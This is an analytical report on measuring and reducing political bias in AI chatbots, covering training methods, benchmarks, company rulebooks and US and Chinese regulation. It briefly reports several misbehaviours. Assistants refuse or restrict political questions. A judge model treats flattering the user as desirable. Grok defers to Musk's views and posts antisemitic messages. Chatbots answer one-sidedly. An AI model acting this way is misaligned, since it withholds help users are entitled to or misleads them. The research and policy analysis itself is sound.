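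The results are weaker than the researchers' phrase "high rates of approval" might suggest. A score of 0.68 falls short of plain agreement, and the averages mask some large drops in approval. When the answer added the other side's case, conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion and liberals' approval fell by 14% on police funding. Angry or slanted questions produced lower ratings than neutral ones. The sample was entirely American, and the researchers did not train a model to seek equal approval, so the study shows that such answers exist but not that training would reliably produce them.

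### Bridging between usual opponents

Some online platforms already use a related idea called bridging, which rewards content that people who usually disagree both like. The best-known example is Community Notes, a feature of the social network formerly called Twitter. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. The core of the published algorithm approximates each rating as

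$$\text{rating} \approx \mu + i_{\text{user}} + i_{\text{note}} + f_{\text{user}} \cdot f_{\text{note}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $i_{\text{user}}$ measures how generous a rater is. The product at the end measures how well the note matches the rater's viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. Only $i_{\text{note}}$, the approval that viewpoint does not explain, counts towards showing the note.

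In a simplified version, the left has viewpoint +1 and the right has −1. Approval of answer X is then 60 plus 30 on the left and 60 minus 30 on the right, while approval of Y is 60 on both sides. X loses the lead it had because the left is larger, and the two answers tie at 60. This kind of bridging therefore removes the majority's advantage but doesn't require equal approval from both sides, so a developer who wanted Y to win would need an additional rule.

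Community Notes can also leave a post without a note when none qualifies, whereas an assistant has to reply. Most notes concern facts, where partisan raters may be useful because they look hard for the other side's mistakes. Stray and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Martel and others that found political motives help crowdsourced fact-checking.

### Which sides count

Equal approval requires a list of sides, and whoever writes the list influences the answer. Stray and colleagues sorted people by their position on each issue instead of by party. This mattered because views on labour unions and the death penalty hardly followed the usual liberal–conservative line. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that tests on a single left–right scale are insufficient.

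In many countries, a balanced answer has to cover more than two sides. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), a news article, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave popular chatbots a candidate test from Denmark's 2022 election and found that they favoured certain parties. Danish voters choose among many parties, so pairing every left-wing argument with a right-wing one would not represent each party fairly. In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had six models choose which of two sentences about rival politicians or parties was more plausible. The models strongly favoured American Democrats over Republicans, but in India they linked the governing BJP with both the most praise and the most blame. The test prompted models to repeat stereotypes, so it is poor evidence about their ordinary answers, but it does show that a scale based on American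 politics may not fit other countries.

Some people might think 16-year-olds should vote in local elections only. A survey that recognises only supporters and opponents of votes at 16 forces these people into one camp or leaves them out. Stray and colleagues suggest identifying the sides from the distribution of opinion. In a population of $n$ people with room for $k$ positions, a method called proportionally representative clustering guarantees representation to any group of at least $n/k$ people with similar views. If 15% of the public want votes in local elections only, they are guaranteed representation when $k$ is seven but not when it is six. The method replaces arguments over which views are reasonable with a choice of $k$, which is easier to inspect but still arbitrary. It also protects any view that enough people hold, however good or bad that view is.

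Equal treatment can favour the powerful, as critics of formal equality have long argued. Stray and colleagues reply that minorities often have less power, and that equal approval gives a small side as much influence as a large one. They add that people disagree about who holds power. Their first point answers the criticism when the weaker side is a minority, but not when it is a majority.

Benchmarks of Overton pluralism count the views in an answer instead of measuring approval. Stray and colleagues describe one by Poole-Dayan and others (2026), whose study had 1,208 participants and scored each answer by the proportion of reasonable perspectives on the question that it included. An answer that covers three of five perspectives would score 60%. Stray and colleagues object that making an answer longer never lowers this score, although each addition may make the answer harder to read or lose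 some readers' approval.

The score also depends on how finely researchers divide opinion. Nie and colleagues' PERSPECTRA dataset lists between four and 18 opinions on each of its 100 topics, with an average of 7.6. An answer with one argument per side would represent both sides but only about a quarter of the opinions on an average topic. Most of these opinions are reasons for or against the same proposal, so omitting one is less serious than omitting a whole position, such as support for votes in local elections only.

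### When balance misleads

False balance occurs when an answer presents a settled matter as open, or a fringe view as if it had the same support as its rivals. Training a model to seek equal approval from both sides can encourage it. Suppose an answer gives the correct turnout among young voters, and 85% of one side approve but only 40% of the other, because many on the second side do not believe the figure. Another answer falsely claims that experts disagree about the figure, and 62% of each side approve. Training for equal approval would favor the second answer.

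Stray and colleagues avoid most such cases by testing disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. They also expect that seeking equal approval will make models more accurate, because people will object to misleading arguments from their opponents. But these objections do not always help. In the turnout example, the better-informed side's approval fell from 85% to 62%, and the result counted as an improvement under the rule because the gap closed. The researchers leave this problem to future experiments. Until those are run, a developer should get the facts right first and seek equal approval only for how an answer presents the values.

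Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes an earlier US attempt to require balance, the Fairness Doctrine of 1949, which obliged broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics said it gave fringe opinions equal time, and many people believe it led stations to avoid controversy altogether. A company that fears complaints about its assistant could similarly have it refuse political questions.

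Accusations of false balance also need checking. One participant in Stray and colleagues' study rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". But whether public money should pay for private schooling is contested, so the participant was expressing a strong opinion and had not identified an error.

An answer can present two sides and still be inaccurate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which Forum AI asked four major chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

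### Tests of finished assistants

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) ran the largest published test of perceived slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements, comparing anonymous answers from 24 models head-to-head on 30 political topics. On 18 of the 30 questions, Republicans and Democrats alike saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which was on average indistinguishable from neutral. Models from Elon Musk's company xAI had the second-strongest perceived left-leaning slant.

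When a model was asked to be neutral, participants found its answers less slanted and of higher quality, and said they trusted them more. One model's original answer on the death penalty argued for abolition and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, while a neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides. But the neutral answers also used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often. Some participants may have rated the answers more favorably because of this cautious tone, which a model can adopt without stating either side's case well.

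The Washington Post ran a smaller test in June 2026. According to Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), the newspaper asked each model more than two dozen questions with personalisation switched off and requested 30-word answers. Journalists recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Business Today gives the results for four companies.

| Company | Both sides | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only |
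|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 93% | 7% | – |
| Anthropic | 57% | 43% | – |
| xAI | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 80% | 3% |

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that half the time, even Arya, the model of the right-wing social network Gab, gave only left-leaning arguments. When the Post asked about *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that allowed companies and unions to spend freely on political campaigns, OpenAI's model supported revisiting the decision, while other models gave several views.

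Thirty words are enough to give both sides, as Google's result confirms. For example, "Supporters say 16-year-olds work and pay tax; opponents say voting belongs with adult responsibilities" takes 14. But these figures measure what a model leaves out when space is short. A model that omits one side in 30 words may include it in 300, so OpenAI's 17% does not estimate how often ChatGPT gives both sides in an ordinary conversation.

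xAI's row shows a different problem. Its model took the left's side on some questions and the right's on others, which makes it look fairly balanced on average, but it gave readers both cases less than a third of the time.

### Why company and outside results differ

Companies' own results look much better. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction, and describes a test for measuring such bias. According to MediaPost's summary, bias in the test usually took the form of a personal opinion, uneven coverage of the two sides, or language that amplified the user's slant. *OpenAI reports 30% reduction in political bias with GPT-5* says that GPT-5 models showed 30% less political bias than earlier ones, and that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT conversations showed measurable signs of bias.

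That last figure is weak evidence about bias on contested questions, because people mostly use ChatGPT for other things. If one conversation in 1,000 raised a contested question, up to a tenth of those conversations could be biased without the total exceeding 0.01%. OpenAI and outside researchers at least agree that models do worse when the user's question is emotionally or politically charged.

Another reason for the gap is that the tests measure different things. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of even-handedness, which checks whether a model helps equally with requests from opposing sides. Anthropic released the requests, so Phan and colleagues could run them on newer models. Their results are useful to compare with the Post's because both tested the same model versions.

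| Model | Even-handedness on paired requests | Both sides in a 30-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 27% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini have nearly the same even-handedness scores but very different balance scores. These results are consistent because a model can write a good speech for either side on request and still argue for one side when someone asks what the voting age should be. A company that reports only the even-handedness score, or a newspaper that reports only the balance score, will give a true but incomplete account of the model.

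The tests also use different judges. Westwood and his co-authors used the public, the Post used journalists, and Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to score all the models, including itself. On their own benchmark, Phan and colleagues found that other leading models ranked the competitors in the same order. Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests for using no human evaluations, assuming a single American left–right scale and not rigorously defining words such as "balance". They also call the tests proprietary, which is unfair to Anthropic, whose test outsiders have rerun.

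Companies also adjust their models to do well on the tests they choose, partly in response to government demands for neutrality. An improvement on a company's own test is therefore weaker evidence than the same improvement on questions the company had not seen. A fixed set of questions can also miss weaknesses in a chatbot's safeguards against taking sides. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found these safeguards easy to get around in all except Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

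### Training a model on mirrored requests

Most of these tests only measure a finished model. In May 2026, Phan and colleagues turned mirrored requests into a training method called Political Consistency Training. They were looking for bias that is hard to see in any single answer, such as an extra caveat for one side or a stricter demand for evidence from the other.

Their benchmark has 50 pairs of subjects from opposite sides of politics, such as gun control and gun rights, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. The model has to argue for and against each subject. Another language model, the judge, compares the two answers in a pair for differences in tone and framing to score sentiment consistency. It also rates how useful each answer is by itself to score helpfulness consistency.

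Either score alone would reward a shortcut. A model that hedges every answer treats both sides alike but helps nobody. A model that enthusiastically adopts whatever view the user requests is helpful but may use misleading rhetoric for one side that it avoids for the other. The training therefore mixes two kinds of request. For some, the reward depends only on how directly and thoughtfully the model helps. For the rest, the reward is a product:

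$$\text{reward} = (\text{balance of framing}) \times (\text{helpfulness})$$

An unhelpful answer gets no reward, however balanced its wording. To score the framing, the judge places each answer between two ready-made examples, one leaning left and one leaning right, and gives the highest reward to answers at the midpoint.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on about 1,000 requests.

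| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | **61.5%** | **95.1%** |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |

After training, the model's score on Anthropic's paired requests, which the training had not used, rose from 82% to 98%. This is good evidence that a developer can make a model more even-handed at little cost and without asking raters for their politics. GPT-5.5's scores also help explain its answers on Christianity and Islam, since a model can help both sides and still frame their subjects differently.

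The evidence that the result is fair is weaker. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the left- and right-leaning examples and judged the answers during training, so if its left-leaning examples are milder than its right-leaning ones, the midpoint will be off-centre. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and checked the examples for it, but they did not test examples written by people. No members of the public rated the trained model's answers, so nobody knows whether either side would approve of them.

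Even better judges could not settle whether both requests in some of the pairs deserve the same treatment. Obama and Reagan had different records, and an accurate critique of one may deserve more caveats than an accurate critique of the other. Training a model to treat them identically could then produce false balance. Mirrored requests therefore work best when both concern the same proposal, such as lowering the voting age, where a fair writer can treat the cases for and against it in the same way.

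Instructions require fewer resources than training, but in this study they achieved less. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness consistency fell by about the same amount, leaving the average almost unchanged.

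## Written rules, public input and government demands

Phan and colleagues trained a model to treat mirrored requests alike, but someone first had to decide that those requests should be treated the same way. A developer can write such decisions down as rules and train the model to follow them, so raters don't have to settle each question one pair of answers at a time. For instance, a rule might require the model to present the arguments on both sides when someone asks about the voting age.

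### From a written principle to a reward

Anthropic's researchers introduced the best-known method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). They called their list of principles a constitution and used it in two stages of training:

1. The model answers a request meant to provoke harmful text, criticises its own answer in the light of a principle drawn at random from the list, and rewrites it. The researchers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.
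2. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request. A judge model reads both answers with a randomly drawn principle and gives the probability that each is the better one. The researchers train a reward model on these probabilities and then run reinforcement learning as usual.

The first version had 16 principles for each stage. The judge supplied about 183,000 comparisons on harmlessness, but people still supplied about 135,000 on helpfulness. The researchers admitted they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and wanted a wider group to redo them.

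This method changes where the comparisons come from but still fits a single score to all of them, so the principles take the place of the raters. If the list contains two principles, "prefer the answer that is fair to both sides" and "prefer the answer that responds most directly", the judge might give the balanced answer B a 90% chance of being better than F, the case for votes at 16, under the first and a 30% chance under the second. When principles are drawn at random, these average to 60%, and the reward model puts B ahead by 0.41, as if 60 of 100 raters had chosen it. If the developer adds three rewordings of the fairness principle, the average rises to 78% and B's lead to 1.27. Repeating a principle increases its weight, much as adding a near-copy of an answer can change a Borda count.

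Newer methods teach the model the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes training models on examples that contain explicit reasoning about the relevant safety rules before the answer. OpenAI removed the rules from the prompt during training so that the model had to learn their content. In the reinforcement learning step, a judge with access to the rules scored the answers.

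According to Halpern and colleagues, one reason developers turned to human comparisons is that people recognise acceptable behaviour much more easily than they can describe it, and nobody can list in advance everything a model should do. The rule "Be fair to both sides", for example, doesn't specify whether allowing votes at 16 in local elections counts as a third side. Judges have to settle such questions thousands of times, and they differ in their answers. When Gaebler and colleagues gave three models the same constitution, one of them ranked answers as if flattering the user were desirable.

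The disagreement among raters therefore recurs among the people who write the principles, and again when the judge applies those principles. But opponents of voting at 16 can at least read a written principle and object to it.

### What the companies' rules require

OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave, in 2024 and has revised it several times. Anthropic published the current version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Google has published a shorter statement of its approach to the Gemini app, along with policy guidelines. xAI publishes some of the instructions that its model Grok receives before a conversation begins. These instructions steer the model without training it, and xAI can change them in minutes.

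| Company and text | Asked for its own opinion | Asked for one side's case | Asked about a settled fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec | Describes the significant views; may decline to take a stance | Gives the strongest arguments for that side | States the fact and doesn't invent a second side |
| Anthropic, constitution | Gives balanced information; keeps a professional's reticence on issues such as abortion | Makes the best case for most viewpoints | Stays accurate even if the subject is politically sensitive |
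| Google, approach to Gemini | Offers several points of view by default | Writes from the perspective the user asked for | Avoids factual errors that could cause serious harm |
| xAI, Grok instructions of July 2025 | Reaches its own conclusion by independent analysis | Researches the subject and forms its own conclusion first | Makes well-substantiated claims even if they are politically incorrect |

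A model that follows any of the first three texts would give something like B when asked for its view on votes at 16, and would write F or A on request. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, these companies want Overton pluralism by default and steerable pluralism when a user asks for it. xAI's instructions instead tell the model to form its own conclusion on contested questions. That requires adopting one side's values, which may make the model less likely to write the other side's speech.

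Grok also shows how hard it is to predict what a written rule will do. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions about contested subjects, although nobody appears to have told it to. xAI responded with an instruction not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The same month, Grok posted antisemitic messages shortly after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that line from the instructions for Grok's account on X but later blamed the episode mainly on other, older instructions.

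Meta appears not to have published a comparable rulebook. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said its goal was for the model to be able to understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue. It reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2%. In 2024, by contrast, Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections. Both policies are compatible with a rule against taking sides, but only Meta's helps someone who wants to understand the dispute.

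All these texts rely on a distinction between contested and settled questions, which the companies draw slightly differently. OpenAI asks its models to give views attention in proportion to their support, particularly support from reliable sources. It makes an exception for violations of fundamental human rights such as slavery, which the model should plainly call wrong. Anthropic asks for several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Neither wording settles cases where people disagree about whether the exception applies. For example, many opponents of abortion think it violates a fundamental right, while many opponents of a ban think the ban would violate one.

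Even so, these rules handle changing opinion better than training on majority approval does. A model fitted to the American majority would have switched sides on same-sex marriage between 1996 and 2026, while one told to present both sides where moral consensus is lacking would have given much the same answer in both years. The risk is that a company has to decide how few supporters a view can have before it no longer counts as part of the dispute.

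A published rule also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes, as the Washington Post's test of 30-word answers showed for OpenAI's model. But it lets outsiders test whether a model follows the rule. Without the Model Spec, a critic could show that ChatGPT leaned to one side, but not that it broke OpenAI's rule.

### Asking the public for principles

A company can ask the public to help choose the principles instead of leaving the choice to a handful of employees. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in 2023 and reported the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). They recruited about 1,000 American adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened them for some familiarity with AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote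 "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 34 votes per participant.

Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and here it found two. The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated levels of agreement in the groups:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} \frac{A_g(s) + 1}{V_g(s) + 2}$$

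Here $A_g(s)$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed with statement $s$, and $V_g(s)$ is the number who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 keep a statement with very few votes from getting an extreme score. With many votes, a statement scores about 0.27 if 90% of one group and 30% of the other accept it, and 0.36 if 60% of each group accept it, regardless of the groups' sizes. This is the Nash rule from Bakker and colleagues' work, applied to groups instead of individuals and to rules instead of answers.

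The researchers merged duplicates and rewrote the highest-ranked statements as 75 principles that a judge could apply. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution at the time. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. One principle favours the answer with the most balanced and objective information on all sides.

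To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained two otherwise similar models, one on each constitution. The models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who compared them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a stereotype test, including age, disability and physical appearance. It also tended to respond to contentious requests by reframing them positively where the other model refused. The two models had similar political leanings on the OpinionQA survey questions.

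That last result suggests that changing the principles doesn't necessarily change a model's politics, perhaps because the underlying language model and the human comparisons on helpfulness stayed the same. The fall in stereotyping is more encouraging, but the experiment compared only one public constitution with one company constitution, so it can't separate the effect of public participation from the effect of the wording it produced.

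*Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people in various countries, who ranked four possible answers to requests that touch on values and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and the company examined the cases where the two rankings differed. OpenAI reported that participants largely agreed with the Model Spec and changed some passages where they did not. It declined other proposals, including one to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, which it feared could lead to large-scale targeting of individuals.

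OpenAI's participants commented on an existing document, whereas Anthropic's could propose any principle they liked. Both companies kept the final decision, so they were consulting the public rather than giving it control. Rejecting a popular proposal can be right, and the fear of mass political targeting is a serious reason to do so. OpenAI published its reasons and the data, so outsiders can see some of what it rejected.

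### Whether agreement on rules flattens too

Choosing statements by broad agreement looks like the procedure that made minority views disappear. The danger is smaller in one respect, because people can agree on a rule without agreeing on an answer, as in Rawls's overlapping consensus. If the rule is to set out all sides, a model that follows it will still present the case for views that few people hold.

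A minority can still be outvoted when the rules are chosen. Suppose 80 of 1,000 participants object to a principle for religious reasons, and everybody else accepts it. If the objectors are spread evenly across two large groups, agreement in each is 92% and the principle scores about 0.85, which is high enough to win easily. If Polis had instead placed the objectors in a third group of their own, the same votes would have given the principle a score of about 0.01. Group-aware consensus protects the minorities that the clustering finds but may not protect others, a weakness it shares with maximin training.

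The procedure also leaves out statements that divide the groups. In Anthropic's experiment, participants disagreed over whether an AI model should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and whether the common good should come before individual liberty, so statements of this kind did not make the final list. When a request brings these values into conflict, the model will follow the judge's reading of the other principles or whatever it learned in pretraining, neither of which participants voted on.

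A developer could keep the disagreement in the document, with a rule such as "where people divide over liberty and the common good, describe both positions". Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) went further in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion, to identify the values behind their answers. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. About 89% thought the resulting map of values was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. This is promising evidence of acceptance among participants, but ranking values by wisdom can still put a minority's value last every time.

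### Rules for the models that governments buy

A public authority could write the rules instead. On 23 July 2025, the White House (2025) issued Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be accurate and objective and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

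According to the White House, the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace but has an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. On the voting age, an agency's assistant could comply with the order by giving B, or by writing F when an employee asks for the case in favour. But the order's neutrality rule fails the test of mirrored requests because it identifies bias on only one side. It names critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism among the ideas it objects to, and no comparable list from the political right. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that President Trump said at the signing that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

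The procurement guidance is milder than this language suggests. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued it in December 2025. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that the guidance bans no particular model but requires vendors to disclose how they built, trained or modified a model. The guidance exempts national security systems and models under free open-source licences. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) adds that these disclosures can include a vendor's filters and standing instructions, and that agencies can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate their own models and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny.

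Agencies have since written the two principles into contracts in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, issued a clause in September 2026 that mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have a model put accuracy and objectivity first when users seek facts or analysis. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. The Pentagon kept the original terms in October 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that its contractors may have 15 business days to answer a written notice about an output that appears to break the rules.

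Critics have welcomed GSA's retreat but are not fully reassured. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman says the changes show how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, objects that "ideological" content could mean very different things to different people. Her objection applies to contested questions. If an official asks an assistant whether a city should lower its voting age and the reply mentions the effect on ethnic minorities, reviewers may disagree about whether that is a relevant consideration or ideology.

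A buyer is entitled to specify what it buys, and an agency that serves the whole public has good reason to want neutral tools. But Crowell & Moring notes that the federal government is the world's largest purchaser and that its demands can affect how companies develop their products. A company that doesn't want to maintain a separate model for the government may apply the government's standard to the model everyone uses.

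### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed to go beyond procurement. On 1 July 2026 its members voted 2–0 to seek comments on a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The argument rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and runs in four steps:

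1. AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers and do what users ask.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect this.
3. A company that secretly steers its model towards some other objective, such as an ideological one, disappoints that expectation.
4. Doing so without adequate disclosure may be deceptive, whatever the company's motive.

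Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the commission's example of a developer who secretly trains a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" in the facts. The proposed policy doesn't cover errors that arise from the limits of the technology. A company can protect itself by disclosing its aims, but a line in the terms of service is unlikely to be enough. According to the National Law Review (2026), the disclosure must "clearly and conspicuously" dispel the idea that the system is designed to give the best possible answer.

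The commission has identified a real problem. AI Central's *The Hidden Agenda*, a sympathetic account, stresses that users cannot detect a hidden objective. Someone who gets F from an assistant can't tell whether it reflects the evidence, the raters or an instruction from management. Existing law also clearly covers some cases. Sayyed (2026), in a comment to the commission, agrees that AI products have no exemption from Section 5 and points to recent cases over false claims about what such products could do. If a company advertises a neutral assistant and secretly tells it to favour one party, the FTC can compare the promise with the conduct.

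The theory is much harder to apply to contested questions, because a question like "Should the voting age be 16?" has no accurate answer. It may still cover the company rules described above, since the National Law Review lists avoiding controversial topics and limiting legal risk among the objectives that could count as steering. A company that quietly makes its assistant decline political questions, or give B to users who asked for a verdict, might then have to disclose this prominently, and publishing a constitution on a separate web page might not be enough.

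The most detailed objection comes from Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign for free expression and users' rights. They argue that no unaltered model exists for the commission to use as a baseline. A model straight from pretraining has little practical use, and every later step requires someone to choose which answers are better. They quote David Rozado and Philip Tetlock's observation that even a representative set of raters will reproduce their society's norms at the time. A developer who trained on majority approval could not claim to have left the truth unaltered either.

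They argue on constitutional grounds that a government can't enforce accuracy in general without judging the content of speech. They compare the policy to an agency ordering any newspaper it considers slanted to change its editorial practices or print a permanent warning. They also point out that a future commission could use the same power against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccines. They accept that the government may choose the models it buys, and that the FTC may pursue specific false statements that cause commercial harm.

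The baseline argument is convincing against a general duty of accuracy but weaker against the narrower reading in Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026), which concerns what companies promise rather than every answer their chatbots give. To show that a company broke a promise of neutrality, the FTC would need evidence of what the company told its customers and the instructions it gave its model, not a perfectly neutral model for comparison. But the proposal also covers implied promises, and the more the commission infers from the mere sale of a chatbot, the closer it comes to setting the standard itself.

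Other critics object to the proposal's origin and its effect on discrimination law. The Lawyers' Committee (2026), a civil rights organisation, wants the commission to withdraw it, arguing that it stems from partisan priorities rather than findings about consumers. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues that removing bias makes AI systems more accurate, since many learn from data that reflect past discrimination. That is plausible for a system that screens loan applicants, because a developer can compare its predictions with repayments. The argument is little help in judging an answer about affirmative action, because people disagree about what fairness requires.

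The FTC's proposal (2026) also claims that federal law overrides state measures such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict, and says the act appears to force companies to alter outputs for ideological ends. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law. Colorado had already replaced its act in May with a version based mainly on notices, before any court ruled on the challenges to it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (29 November 2026) still described the FTC's text as a proposed statement, so it had not yet become the commission's official policy. Even a final policy statement would only announce how the FTC reads the law and would not bind the courts.

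### A consensus set by the state

China's government directly regulates what models generate. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". Providers must prevent content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

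The 2024 technical standard *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* set numerical requirements for these duties. Providers have to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and may refuse no more than 5% of the second. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a provider can't comply by making the model refuse all political questions. A separate test checks whether the model's answers are acceptable.

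These rules resemble a constitution written by the state alone. Developers can use the same methods, with written principles, judges and reward models, but the state decides which questions are open to debate. Whether Taiwan should be independent is contested, but Chinese law treats one answer as settled. Nothing in the training process would reveal whether an answer reflects a legal requirement or general agreement, and a user who gets the same answer from every licensed assistant may assume it is generally accepted. The state intends this flattening of opinion, so recruiting more representative raters would not correct it.

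### Who may decide what is neutral

Defenders of public rules argue that companies are less accountable than governments. No voter chose the employees who write the Model Spec or Claude's constitution, and a company can change its text without asking anyone. Voters can remove a government, and an American agency normally has to publish its reasons, accept comments and defend its decisions in court. If one assistant's answers reach millions of people, its rules arguably belong with other matters that a society decides in public. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington research institute, makes the related argument that the integrity of AI answers has become a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for so much.

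The opposing argument is that a government is a party to most political disputes. A minister who wants to lower the voting age, for example, has an interest in how assistants describe the proposal. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite a US Supreme Court ruling that it is not the government's job to correct what it considers bias in private speech. Users who dislike one company's idea of balance can try a rival's, but a national rule applies to every provider. The rule may also change with each election, so that an answer considered neutral under one president is considered ideological under the next.

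Formal accountability can also be weak in practice. The public had 24 days to comment on the FTC's proposal after its official publication, and five days before the deadline the docket listed 40 comments. About 1,000 people helped write Anthropic's experimental constitution. The FTC's commenters had a legal right to be heard, which Anthropic's participants lacked, but Anthropic's exercise reached a broader cross-section of the public.

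The reply is stronger on content, because elections give a government authority to choose a policy but not to decide which objections to it are reasonable. The case for public authority is stronger on procedure, since a law could require developers to publish their rules on contested questions, report how people on each side rate the answers, and keep the promises they advertise. Officials could enforce these requirements without ruling on whether B is neutral, although whoever designed the survey would still have to choose which sides to ask.
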